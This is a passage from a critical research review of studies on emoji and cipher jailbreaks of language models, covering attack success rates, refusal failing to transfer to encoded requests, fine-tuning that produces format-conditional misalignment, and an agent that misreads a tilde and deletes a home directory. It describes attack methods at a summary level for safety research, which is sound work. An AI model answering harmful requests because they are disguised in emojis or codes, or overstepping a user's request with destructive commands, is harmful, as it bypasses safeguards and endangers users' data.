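| Llama 3 8B | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 36 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44 | 10 | 44 |

Restoring the words lowered the average by 18 points, and removing the decoration lowered it by 4. Removing the decoration changed the ratios for GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and both Qwen models by one answer at most. This counts against playful tone as the main explanation, at least for tone set by decorative emojis. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a possible exception, since its ratio fell by 14 points with either change.

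Cui and colleagues argue that decoration still has some effect, because requests with only decorative emojis drew more harmful answers than requests with none. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 40% with decoration and 14% without. However, the 40% comes from the fifty requests and the 14% from all 520. The same comparison for Qwen2.5-72B gives 10% with decoration and 30.3% without, which would mean decoration made the model safer.

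The Qwen2.5-72B figures also conflict with the earlier finding that its increase came mostly from rewording. On the full set, most of the increase remained when words replaced the emojis, but on the subset, restoring only the sensitive words removed most of it. The subset consists of especially toxic requests, so the restored words may have been easier to recognise as harmful, but that is a guess. Nobody has run all the versions on the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the effect on this model comes from emojis.

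Rewording has less effect on the results of Cui and colleagues' tests of emojis combined with existing attacks. They took prompts from PAIR and TAP, in which another language model repeatedly revises a request, and from DeepInception, which relies on fiction. They kept each prompt's structure, replaced only the sensitive terms and added decoration. The harmfulness ratio rose by between 2 and 30 points in all 21 combinations of model and method. The average rose from 43% to 57% for PAIR, from 42% to 55% for TAP and from 13% to 27% for DeepInception. This increase of about 14 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of emojis alone than the gap of nearly 50 points between the emoji requests and the originals, though it applies to prompts already designed to defeat refusal.

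To test other languages, they translated the fifty rewritten requests with Google Translate. Averaged over the seven models, the ratio was 51% in English, 48% in French, 44% in Spanish, 43% in Chinese and 36% in Russian, so the effect evidently does not require English wording. But the results for the other four languages have no plain or emoji-free versions to compare with, so they don't show how much the emojis contributed. Some of the machine translations may also have been harder for a model to process.

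Cui and colleagues may have raised all of these rates by telling the models to answer directly and briefly, which they did because the models otherwise tended to explain the emojis at length. This instruction conflicts with refusal, as in competing objectives. If the original requests also included it, their low ratios show that it had little effect on its own, but it may have had more effect in combination with emojis.

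The figures may also be imprecise. GPT-4o was the only judge, and Cui and colleagues say they repeated every experiment three times but don't report how much the results varied between runs. All the ratios from the fifty-request tests are even whole-number percentages, as a single run would give, whereas averages of three runs would usually fall between those values.

### Lower rates in small models

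In *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Gopinadh and Hussain (2026) found far lower rates. They wrote 50 emoji prompts and ran them locally on four small open models. A keyword program sorted the replies, and a person then checked them. Replies counted as "successful" if they contained restricted content, "partial" if they were ambiguous, and "failed" if they were refusals or unrelated to the request. Many of the partial replies took the prompt in a harmless sense.

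| Model | Successful | Partial | Failed | Compliance as reported | Compliance as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 18 | 29 | 88% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 100% |

Gopinadh and Hussain conclude that the models differ significantly, on the basis of a chi-square statistic of 32.94. This test compares the observed counts with those one would expect if all the models behaved alike:

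χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The four models gave 13 successful, 73 partial and 114 failed replies, so the expected counts for each model are 3.25, 18.25 and 28.5. These give a chi-squared statistic of 9.41, less than a third of the reported value. With four models and three outcomes, the test has 6 degrees of freedom, and the statistic would have to exceed 12.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Even the largest difference in successes, between none in 50 for Qwen 2 7B and five in 50 for Gemma 2 9B, is not quite significant on an exact test (p = 0.056). The data therefore don't establish that Qwen 2 7B resists emoji prompts better than the others.

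The compliance figures are also wrong by the paper's own definition, which counts only successful replies as non-compliant. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have identical counts, so their compliance rates must be equal, but the paper gives 66% and 88%. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text*, which Gopinadh published alone in August 2026, reports the same success rates, compliance figures and chi-square value for the same models, so the two papers amount to one experiment. It also treats the compliance gap between Gemma and Mistral as evidence that they resolve ambiguity differently, but identical counts cannot support that conclusion.

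More fundamentally, neither paper compares the emoji prompts with plain versions, so a 10% success rate could mean that emojis raised the rate, lowered it or made no difference. For Mistral 7B, they may well have lowered it, since in a later test, described below, the model gave harmful answers to 91% of plain requests.

Llama 3 8B is the only model that both Cui and colleagues and Gopinadh and Hussain tested. Its rate was 28.5% in Cui and colleagues' study and 6% in Gopinadh and Hussain's, a difference too large to be due to chance. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this gap. Cui and colleagues' reviewers corrected rewritings that had lost their original meaning, whereas many of Gopinadh and Hussain's prompts keep so few words that even a person might be unsure what the request is. More than a third of the replies in Gopinadh and Hussain's study were partial. Cui and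 colleagues also used the instruction to answer directly, which would have discouraged vague replies.

The scoring method can affect the measured success rate as much as the prompts do. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports two success rates for the same replies to disguised requests, pooled over several models. The rate is 62.3% if partly harmful replies count as successes, and 7.1% if only replies that a judge rated fully harmful count. If Gopinadh and Hussain had counted partial replies, their rates would have been 40% to 50%, and Qwen 2 7B would have ranked as the least safe model instead of the safest.

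### Separating refusal from confusion

The same author later ran a larger test that deals with several of these problems. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) used 300 harmful requests and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each request had a plain version and six altered ones, giving 10,500 replies in total. A large language model sorted most of them into four groups: harmful answers, safe answers, failures to understand, and a few replies that were impossible to classify. A person who checked 100 randomly chosen replies agreed with 93% of the labels.

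| Form of request | Harmful | Safe | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis around the text | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Digits for letters, plus emojis | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64, plus emojis | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Emojis around intact text slightly lowered the overall rate of harmful answers, but the rate for Mistral 7B, which had hardly any safeguards to begin with, rose from 91.0% to 98.7%. Subtracting its answers from the totals leaves 70 harmful answers to 1,200 plain requests for the other four models, and only 8 to the requests with emojis. The emoji version also put the text inside a question, so this drop may not come from the emojis alone.

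Maddula's emojis surround the text and never replace a word, so this result fits with Cui and colleagues' finding that decoration adds little. It also covers a case they didn't test, in which decoration is added to the original requests. It provides no evidence about replacing words with emojis, where they found most of the effect.

The Base64 results show why low rates of harmful answers in small models are hard to interpret. Of the 343 plain requests that drew a harmful answer, the same model failed to understand 299 when they were encoded in Base64, and answered only 34 safely. Mistral 7B answered one encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce and another with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Even among the Base64 requests that the models apparently understood, fewer than 1% drew a harmful answer. However, a short refusal counts as understanding in this scheme, though it may only be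 a reaction to strange text. The test included no harmless requests, so it is also unclear whether the models understand harmless Base64 any better.

### Emoticons mistaken for code

When a model can act, misunderstanding a symbol can be dangerous. In *False Friends in the Shell*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied typed emoticons, which can look like program code. In their leading example, a user asks an assistant to delete a temporary folder and ends the message with a tilde (~) to sound relaxed. A tilde also stands for the user's home directory in Unix systems, and GPT-4.1 mini produced a command to delete the home directory instead of the temporary folder.

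Jiang and colleagues built 3,757 test cases around coding tasks in which such a mix-up was plausible and ran each one five times on six models from 2025. On average, 38.6% of the replies did something other than what the user wanted, with rates ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. More than 90% of the wrong replies were valid code, so a syntax check would not catch them. Another model classified about half of these as likely to cause damage outside the scope of the request, such as deleting the wrong files. The models asked for clarification in 0.4% of all replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four-fifths of those.

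It is unclear how many of the errors the emoticons caused, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the requests vague and their main results have no emoticon-free version for comparison. The requests often omitted the object, so that the emoticon stood where a file name might go. A model asked to "delete the directory" may choose the wrong one even if the request contains no tilde. When they warned the models in a smaller test that the user liked emoticons, the error rate fell from 39.1% to 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose from 49.0% to 52.6% for GLM-4.6. They take the weak effect of the warnings as a sign that the confusion lies deep in the models' representations, but vague requests would explain it equally well.

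These failures have a different cause from the ones Cui and colleagues found. Here the model does not understand a harmless request, whereas GPT-4o usually recognised harmful emoji requests and still answered many of them. More refusal training would not help with the tilde, because the request should not be refused. A model would avoid the mistake by asking what the user meant.

### Emojis in pictures and tests of newer models

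Some chat models also accept images, and an emoji in an image does not pass through the text tokeniser. *ECHA* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an attack that presents emojis visually. The attack got past the models' safeguards on the first attempt in more than 81% of cases. Cui and colleagues see the splitting of emojis into byte fragments as one source of the problem, but this cannot explain a success with emojis in images. The attack also relies on partly hidden text and an innocent-sounding scenario, so the 81% does not measure the effect of the emojis alone.

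As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of emoji requests on a chat model released in 2026. The newest model Cui and colleagues tested dates from December 2024, the emoticon and image studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Maddula leaves the most capable models to future work. Developers may have trained newer models on emoji requests since Cui and colleagues published their results, and newer models may also read emojis better, so the earlier rates could be too high or too low for newer models.

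The closest evidence on 2026 models concerns altered Chinese characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests whether models can classify disguised text for moderation, rather than whether they decide to answer it. When characters from other scripts replaced some of the Chinese ones, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on the benchmark's conditional accuracy measure, and a prompt that mentioned the disguise raised this to 76.8%. For most other combinations of model and disguise, the same prompt made little difference or lowered the score.

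## Experiments that teach models an invented code

Outsiders don't know what safety data a finished chat model was trained on, so they can't show by testing it that gaps in that data caused its failures. An invented code removes this uncertainty. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (September 2026), Mohan Li and colleagues taught such codes to chat models and compared how well the models' abilities and refusals carried over to the codes.

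### Measuring ability and refusal together

The main code rewrote the letters of a text by a fixed rule, and anyone who knew the rule could recover the original exactly. Mohan Li and colleagues chose the code in advance instead of searching for one that stopped models from refusing. Some models learned it through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and others from examples in the prompt, which leave the model unchanged.

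Each model then took the same tests in plain English and in code. Three sets of 100 questions measured ability, drawn from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school maths problems in words). Another 100 requests from AdvBench, none of which appeared in the training examples, measured safety. Two other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an answer counted as unsafe if both gave it at least 3. Cui and colleagues' harmfulness ratio counts only scores of 5, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. A person checked 300 of GPT-4.1 mini's coded answers and found that the automatic labels were right for 93%.

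The results come down to four percentages:

| | Plain English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ability questions answered correctly | U_o | U_t |
| Harmful requests answered unsafely | A_o | A_t |

If refusal depended only on what a request means, rewriting the request would make no difference. A model that read the code perfectly would have U_t = U_o and A_t = A_o. Most models read a new code imperfectly, but that should make them safer. Suppose a model understands a share r of the coded requests, treats those as it would in plain English and gives harmless, confused replies to the rest. Then

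A_t = r × A_o

and A_t can never exceed A_o. Mohan Li and colleagues use the term "alignment–utility asymmetry" for the opposite result, in which ability in the code stays close to its plain level while unsafe answers rise far more.

### Llama 3 8B after harmless training

Before training on the code, Llama 3 8B answered no coded ability questions correctly and gave no unsafe answers to coded harmful requests. Mohan Li and colleagues then trained it on coded material that contained no harmful requests. After this training, it averaged 59.7% on the three ability tests in plain English and 59.6% in code. Averaged over three training runs, it gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of the plain harmful requests and 40.3% of the coded ones. If the model's refusals had depended only on what a request meant, the coded rate would have been at most 1.7%.

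The model refused even less often than the 40.3% figure implies. In one run, it complied with 41% of coded harmful requests, refused 10% and gave unclear replies to 49%. Excluding the unclear replies, it complied four times out of five.

Exam questions differ from harmful requests in more ways than being harmless, so equal exam scores don't prove that the model understood the requests equally well in code and in plain text. Mohan Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each of the 100 harmful requests, with the same subject, structure and approximate length. One is a request for an article on protecting endangered species. They gave these to four models whose training had included some harmful examples. When the requests were in code rather than plain text, the share of harmless requests that the models answered properly fell by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, while the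 share of harmful requests that they answered unsafely rose by 51 to 64 points. This is better evidence of the asymmetry than the exam scores, because the harmless requests need the same kind of open-ended answer as the harmful ones.

The pattern also appeared in larger models and with other codes. Unsafe answers rose from 2% to 63% for Llama 3 70B and from 11% to 67% for Gemma 4 31B, while no ability score changed by more than four points. With two other families of letter code, Llama 3 8B's rates of unsafe answers in code were 73.3% and 66.7%, close to the 67.7% for the main code under the same conditions. The effect was much weaker in three-turn conversations, where Llama 3 8B's rate after harmless training was 12.7% in plain English and 15.3% in code.

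The low rates for plain requests may depend on wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench relies heavily on words with overtly negative associations. Removing those words while keeping the intent led ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to answer many requests they would otherwise have refused. The strongest version of the method had attack success rates of 90% to 100%. So even in plain English, refusal of AdvBench requests doesn't closely follow their meaning. A code hides the same words, which may account for much of the gap between coded and plain requests. Researchers could check by rewriting the requests without those words and then putting them into code. If the words explain the gap, the code should add little to the attack success rate.

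### The effect of harmful examples

The most quotable figures come from tests on commercial models, but a tenth of the examples that taught those models the code were harmful requests with unsafe answers. The next table separates the two conditions, and its last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely.

| Model | Learned the code from | Harmful examples | Plain | Code |
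|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | None | 1.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | None | 17.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | None | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | 10% | 2.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt | None | 0 | 28 |
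| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt | 10% | 0.0 | 12.0 |

For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, about 60% of the gap between plain and coded requests remains when the prompt contains only harmless examples. For Gemini 3 Flash, only a quarter remains, so its rise from 2.3% to 43.0% mostly reflects what the harmful examples demonstrated. There is no result for GPT-4.1 mini with only harmless examples, so it is unknown how much of its 74.3% comes from the code alone.

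Claude 4 Sonnet gave unsafe answers more often without the harmful examples (28 in a hundred) than with them (12 in a hundred), a difference unlikely to be chance. The model, or a filter on its input, may have detected the purpose of the conversation from the harmful examples. Mohan Li and colleagues stress that unsafe answers appear even without harmful examples, as they did for both models, but they don't explain why removing the examples should make Claude less safe.

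In Llama 3 8B, unsafe coded answers rose steadily with the share of harmful examples, to 61.3% at 5% and 79.7% at 20%. Unsafe plain-text answers reached only 5.3%. Ability showed no consistent trend. As the share rose from zero to 20% in the one run with a breakdown, compliance rose from 41% to 77%, refusals fell from 10% to none, and unclear replies fell from 49% to 23%. Most of the extra compliance therefore replaced unclear replies rather than refusals. The harmful examples may have taught the model how to answer such requests in code, as well as making it more willing to.

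Misbehaviour that appears only in a certain format has also been found in experiments without a cipher. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat and programming answers with hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to put its answer inside a piece of Python code. Harmful examples can evidently cause bad behaviour in the format they came in while barely changing behaviour elsewhere, so a model that misbehaves rarely in plain text but often in a cipher needn't be one whose refusals failed to transfer.

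Mohan Li and colleagues tested whether other trained behaviours also weaken in code. They first measured sycophancy, meaning how often a model sides with the user's stated view over the reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 68.7% of coded cases, up from 52.0% in plain English, and GPT-4.1 mini in 70.3%, up from 56.0%. They also asked questions about two people, such as whether a janitor or a professor had done better at school, where the text gave no grounds for choosing either. Choices that matched a stereotype rose in code from 2.0% to 15.7% for Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

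All of these tests used the version with 10% harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues' models learned only to write flawed code, but they also misbehaved on unrelated questions, so the harmful examples here might have increased sycophancy and stereotyping too. The stereotype measure also leaves out choices of the other person, so it can't distinguish a stronger stereotype from a greater willingness to guess. Repeating both tests without the harmful examples would show whether the finding extends beyond refusal.

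### Whether the training weakened refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety even when it doesn't teach a code. In *SafeGene* (2026), training five families of models on ordinary tasks raised their average rate of unsafe answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial losses of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K. Mohan Li and colleagues also took some of their harmless material from GSM8K. Earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that the size of the loss depends on which harmless examples are used. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that the loss occurs because such training disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that produces refusals.

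Mohan Li and colleagues reply that Llama 3 8B still refused in plain English, where its unsafe rate was only 1.7% after training. This rules out a general loss of refusal, but not one confined to the code. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) saw a largely confined loss in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, where they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with a fixed template, a standard text placed around every request. On 400 harmful requests, unsafe answers rose from 4.8% to 46.4% in the same template, but only from 2.8% to 8.1% in a simpler one. The loss wasn't always confined to the training template, though. Training with the simpler template raised the unsafe rate to 11.0% in that template and 20.5% in the other.

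A code sets a format apart far more clearly than a template does. Llama 3 8B was trained on thousands of coded requests, all with helpful answers, so it may have learned to answer any request written in the code. The 40.3% could therefore come from this habit, which would apply only to coded text, or from refusal never having extended to the code.

Mohan Li and colleagues added examples of refusal to Llama 3 8B's training, either in plain English or in the code. Plain refusals barely changed the rate of unsafe coded answers, which went from 40.3% to 38.3%. The same refusals in code reduced it to 8.3%, without lowering the ability scores. They conclude that refusal learned in one form doesn't transfer automatically to another. But the experiment can't decide between the two explanations, because both predict this result. Coded refusals would also break a habit of always answering in code.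 The ability tests are also a weak check for over-refusal, and the harmless twins would have been a better one, since exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests.

The tests with examples in the prompt are more informative because they involve no training that could damage the model. With only harmless examples, Gemini 3 Flash went from 1% to 11% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 0% to 28%. A long series of helpful coded answers might still create a temporary habit, but that habit would have to take effect within a single conversation and overcome intact safety training.

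In another variant, the models restated every request in plain English before answering. Unsafe answers to coded harmful requests fell to 14.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 49.3% to 20.7% for Gemma 7B, close to Gemma's 17.7% for plain English requests. Both models could still refuse, and seeing the request in ordinary words restored most of their refusals. Copying internal activations from the plain request into the coded one also restored refusal. These results favour the view that the code failed to trigger a working safeguard, though a learned habit of answering coded requests could also stop once plain English appears.

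The restated request also complicates the idea that refusal depends on an answer's first few words. A strict version of shallow alignment would predict that a reply that doesn't start with a refusal is likely to comply, but in many cases the model still refused after writing out the entire request. Refusal may instead depend on the first few words after the restated request.

Two of the fine-tuned models provide weaker evidence about transfer than Llama 3 8B does. Mistral 7B answered 80.3% of AdvBench requests unsafely before it learned any code, so it had little refusal behaviour to transfer. Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to do arithmetic in the code, so it fails the condition that ability should survive. However, it could evidently still follow ordinary instructions in the code, since it answered 83.7% of the coded harmless twins properly, against 85.3% in plain English. Its unsafe answers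 rose from 3.7% to 67.0%.

### When noise makes the code unreadable

If a model must understand a request before it can answer it unsafely, corrupting the code should reduce both ability and unsafe answers. Mohan Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with random deletions, substitutions and insertions. Each cell in the table gives the mean score on the three coded ability tests, followed by the percentage of coded harmful requests answered unsafely. Without these errors, the figures were 57.9 and 67.7%.

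| Noise level | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.9 / 64.3 | 49.7 / 64.0 | 51.7 / 65.7 |
| 20% | 8.7 / 18.0 | 9.0 / 29.7 | 4.9 / 60.7 |
| 40% | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 36.0 |

The results for deletions and substitutions are as expected. With insertions, however, the model still gave unsafe answers to 36% of the requests when its ability score was practically zero. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that a model must understand a request before it can give an unsafe answer.

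Mohan Li and colleagues suggest that the model can still get the gist of a message after extra symbols are inserted, because the original symbols all remain in order and a general instruction needs less exact reading than an exam question. To check, people read the replies at a noise level of 30%. Of the replies to harmful requests, 37% followed the instruction coherently and another 7% were partly related to it. For the harmless twins, the figures were 28% and 12%. The model could therefore still understand a good part of what it received, even though it scored 1% or less on each exam.

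The scoring probably exaggerated the collapse as well. Random guesses on four-option questions would be right about a quarter of the time, but at the higher noise levels the model scored close to zero on MMLU. In the fine-tuning tests, answers to ability questions earned credit only if the model first recovered the original question, a requirement that didn't apply to harmful requests. A model that understood the gist of its inputs but garbled their wording would therefore fail the ability questions and could still give harmful answers.

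The evidence is still consistent with the idea that some understanding must come first, but near-zero exam scores can't establish that a model understands nothing. However, the noise tests used the version of the model trained on 10% harmful examples, and both those examples and the test requests came from AdvBench. A model that knows what such requests usually look like might need only a few readable fragments to produce a harmful answer. Repeating the insertion test after harmless training would show how much this familiarity helped.

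### Reasoning models and provider filters

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which gives it a chance to restate a coded request in plain words. Such restating helped Llama 3 8B, so reasoning models might do better. In April 2026, Mohan Li and colleagues tested the commercial models Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet with their default reasoning settings, along with GPT-5.3 Instant. In each case, 10% of the examples in the prompt were harmful. The table sorts the replies to 100 coded harmful requests in one run.

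| Model | Complied | Refused in code | Refused in plain English | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 42 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14 | 79 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1 | 26 | 70 | 3 |

Being able to reason did not protect Gemini 3 Flash, although its refusals show that its safety training still had some effect in the code. Claude 4 Sonnet usually replied in the code with a refusal. Its caution also seems to have affected harmless questions, since it sometimes withheld an answer or asked for clarification on coded multiple-choice questions, which lowered its MMLU score.

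GPT-5.3 Instant mostly abandoned the code and refused in ordinary English. Mohan Li and colleagues suggest that a filter or general fallback policy stopped the exchange, and they warn that a low unsafe rate doesn't prove that the asymmetry is absent. Their caution is fair for the 70 refusals in English, which could be a reaction to strange text. But of the 30 replies that stayed in code, 26 were refusals and only one complied. Refusal seems to have carried over to the code for at least these requests, so the model is a partial counterexample to the asymmetry.

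Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies, which the system labelled as refusals, and Mohan Li and colleagues left both models out of the results. They attribute this change from Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour to new filtering by the provider. Because they had access only through a commercial interface, they couldn't tell which part of the system had stopped the answer. The filter may have reacted to the code itself or to the harmful examples in the prompt. Excluding the two models makes sense in a study of how refusal generalises, because an empty reply doesn't show whether the model understood the request. For a user, though, both models were safe against these coded requests, and averages that omit them would make commercial systems look more vulnerable than they were.

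### How closely an invented code resembles an emoji

Mohan Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to codes that work on individual characters. Such a code preserves every word exactly, while emojis often don't, so neither ambiguity nor a change of wording can explain the rise in unsafe answers. Those are two of the main alternative explanations for Cui and colleagues' emoji results. The code experiments can therefore show that a safety gap is possible without ambiguity or changed wording, but not how much of the emoji effect those two factors cause.

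In these experiments, the model also answered in the code, and encoded answers accounted for most of Base64's effect. Coded requests with plain answers would be much closer to the usual emoji request, and the rates could well be lower.

The order of learning also differs between invented codes and emojis. Llama 3 8B was taught the code after it had learned to refuse, so its safety training could not cover the code. Pretraining exposes chat models to emojis before they learn to refuse. If a model already represents an emoji similarly to the word it stands for when safety training begins, refusal is more likely to extend to emojis than to an invented code, even if the safety data contain no emojis.

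Later training could still undo that advantage. Instruction data may contain many harmless conversations with emojis but hardly any refusals with them, much as Llama 3 8B's coded material contained only helpful answers. A model could learn from such data to answer messages that contain emojis, and how strongly it learned this would depend on how often the data paired emojis with refusals.

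## What tokenisers and training data show

Mismatched generalisation can explain the emoji results only if emojis are common in pretraining but rare in safety data. The evidence on both points is indirect and comes from how tokenisers split emojis, samples of public web text, and publicly released safety datasets.

### Emojis and words as tokens

Cui and colleagues ran 1,393 single-character emojis through the tokenisers of several models. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B tokenisers split more than 97% of the emojis into two or more tokens. Two of the paper's examples are below, with the matching words.

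| Tokeniser | Input | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 📜 | 63309, 250 |
| GPT-4o | scroll | 22699 |
| Llama 3 | 🦠 | 9468, 99, 254 |
| Llama 3 | microbe | 41543, 1395 |

The scroll emoji consists of the bytes F0 9F 93 9C, and the emojis for books and a mobile phone start with the same three bytes. GPT-4o's tokeniser has evidently merged those three into one token and left the last byte separate. Llama 3's tokeniser merges only F0 9F.

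Cui and colleagues also found that emojis share hardly any tokens with the corresponding words, and argue that this gives emojis a separate channel to express the same meaning. But the lack of overlap follows from UTF-8, which encodes emojis using only byte values of 128 or more and unaccented English words using only lower values. The two could not share a token even if tokenisers never split emojis. "Cake" and its Russian translation, "торт", have no tokens in common either. Models routinely learn from context that different tokens have similar meanings, so the lack of overlap can't by itself explain why refusal would fail.

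### Whether split emojis are rare

Cui and colleagues infer from the splitting that emojis are rare in pretraining data, because a tokeniser's vocabulary reflects the text used to build it. Byte-pair encoding merges only the most frequent sequences, so a split emoji was too infrequent in that text to get one of the roughly 100,000 to 200,000 places in the vocabulary.

That limit is high. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) uses 175 gigabytes of English text, in which the 700,000th most frequent word-like string still occurs 272 times. Such a string is far too rare to enter a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. But Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, a figure cited in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). At about 4.4 bytes per token, that is some 900 times as much text, and at the same rate the string would occur about 250,000 times in it.

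The inference is even weaker for Llama 3. Its tokeniser has the same number for the fragment F0 9F, 9468, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo tokeniser, which would be unlikely if the two had been built independently. Meta seems to have reused part of OpenAI's vocabulary. If so, the splits reflect the text OpenAI used more than the data Meta trained Llama 3 on.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues estimated how often a model encounters these fragments in training. They ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through Qwen3.8's tokeniser and weighted the results by several guesses at the model's pretraining mixture. They estimated that a typical single-byte token of the kind used in emojis and other non-English characters occurs 10 million to 100 million times per trillion tokens. As a check, they measured the length of the vector that a model stores for each token, since training changes this length from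 its starting value. In all four models they examined, the only such bytes still near their starting values were the 13 that never occur in valid UTF-8. For Qwen3.8, the frequency estimated from vector length agreed with the first estimate to within a factor of four, but vector length was a poor guide to frequency in two of the other models.

The model is therefore familiar with the pieces of an emoji, but not necessarily with the emoji itself, because the same bytes also occur in rare Chinese characters and many other symbols. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, emojis account for 25% of these single-byte fragments, and these emoji fragments make up about one token in 4,400. This undercounts emoji tokens because it leaves out whole emojis and longer fragments such as F0 9F. Models behave as if they had seen emojis often enough to learn their meanings. GPT-4o splits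 nearly all emojis into multiple tokens, yet it still recognised harmful intent in most of Cui and colleagues' emoji requests.

Splitting emojis into several tokens might still make them harder to process. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested RoBERTa, an older language model with a byte-level tokeniser, on judging how two sentences relate. Emojis lowered its accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the tokeniser breaking them into meaningless fragments. However, the model had learned the task from formal, edited text, so it might have done worse on emojis even if each had been a single token. Training the same model twice, once with a token for every emoji and once without, would separate the two causes. Comparing how often the two versions refuse harmful requests written with emojis would show whether splitting affects refusal.

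### The company emojis keep in web text

Cui and colleagues next searched about 100,000 samples from C4, a public corpus of web pages, for the 61 emojis that occurred more than 20 times in their 520 rewritten requests. They found 398 entries containing at least one of these emojis and used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry was toxic. Of the 61 emojis, 20 (32.8%) appeared in entries judged toxic, which included gambling, illegal downloads, fraud and pornography. Cui and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text may make a model more tolerant of harmful requests containing the same emojis.

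The 32.8% is a share of emojis, not of web pages, and few entries lie behind it. If each entry contained only one of the 61 emojis, there would be about 6.5 entries per emoji. Suppose that 6% of entries were toxic, scattered at random, and that one toxic entry was enough for an emoji to count. The expected share of emojis with a toxic context would then be

1 − 0.94^6.5 ≈ 33%

which is almost exactly the reported figure. Cui and colleagues also group emojis by the proportion of their entries that were toxic, with a top group of one half or more. But an emoji with six entries needs only three toxic ones to get there.

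The choice of emojis probably raised the figure too. All 61 came from rewritten harmful requests, many about money or hacking, and emojis for these topics are also common in spam. There is no comparable figure for other emojis or for the words these emojis replaced. If "money" and "password" appear in toxic contexts just as often, those contexts can't explain why models refuse requests that use the words but answer ones that use the emojis.

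Toxic contexts would not obviously weaken refusal, either. A model that had often seen an emoji beside descriptions of fraud might associate it with fraud and refuse more readily. Cui and colleagues think the exposure may help models understand malicious intent as well as lead them to tolerate it. In one of their case studies, a decorative emoji often appeared in descriptions of games, which might lead a model to treat a harmful request as part of a game. That effect would come from harmless contexts, and it fits the playful-tone explanation better than the polluted-data explanation.

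C4 may also differ from the data used to train the seven chat models. Even if it is similar, finding the same emojis in toxic pages and in successful requests shows only that they occur in both. A better test would be whether emojis that appear in more toxic contexts draw more unsafe answers. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train models on text with those contexts changed.

The search gives a rough estimate of how common emojis are. About one entry in 250 contained at least one of the 61, which make up less than 2% of all emojis. At that rate, about four million pages in a billion would contain at least one of these 61. Even if emojis are a small share of pretraining text, a model gets many chances to learn the common ones.

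### What open safety datasets contain

Mismatched generalisation depends more on how rare emojis and encodings are in safety data. Wei and colleagues could only infer how rare they are. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) notes that developers of frontier models keep their safety data closed even when they release the models, so any count of emojis and encodings has to start with open datasets.

WildJailbreak, one of the largest safety training datasets, contains about 262,000 synthetic requests with answers. Of these, 50,050 are openly harmful, 82,728 are harmful but disguised, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble the other two kinds. To disguise a request, a language model applied two to seven tactics that researchers had collected from real conversations. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand and then used GPT-4 to find more, which gave 5,688 distinct groups of tactics.

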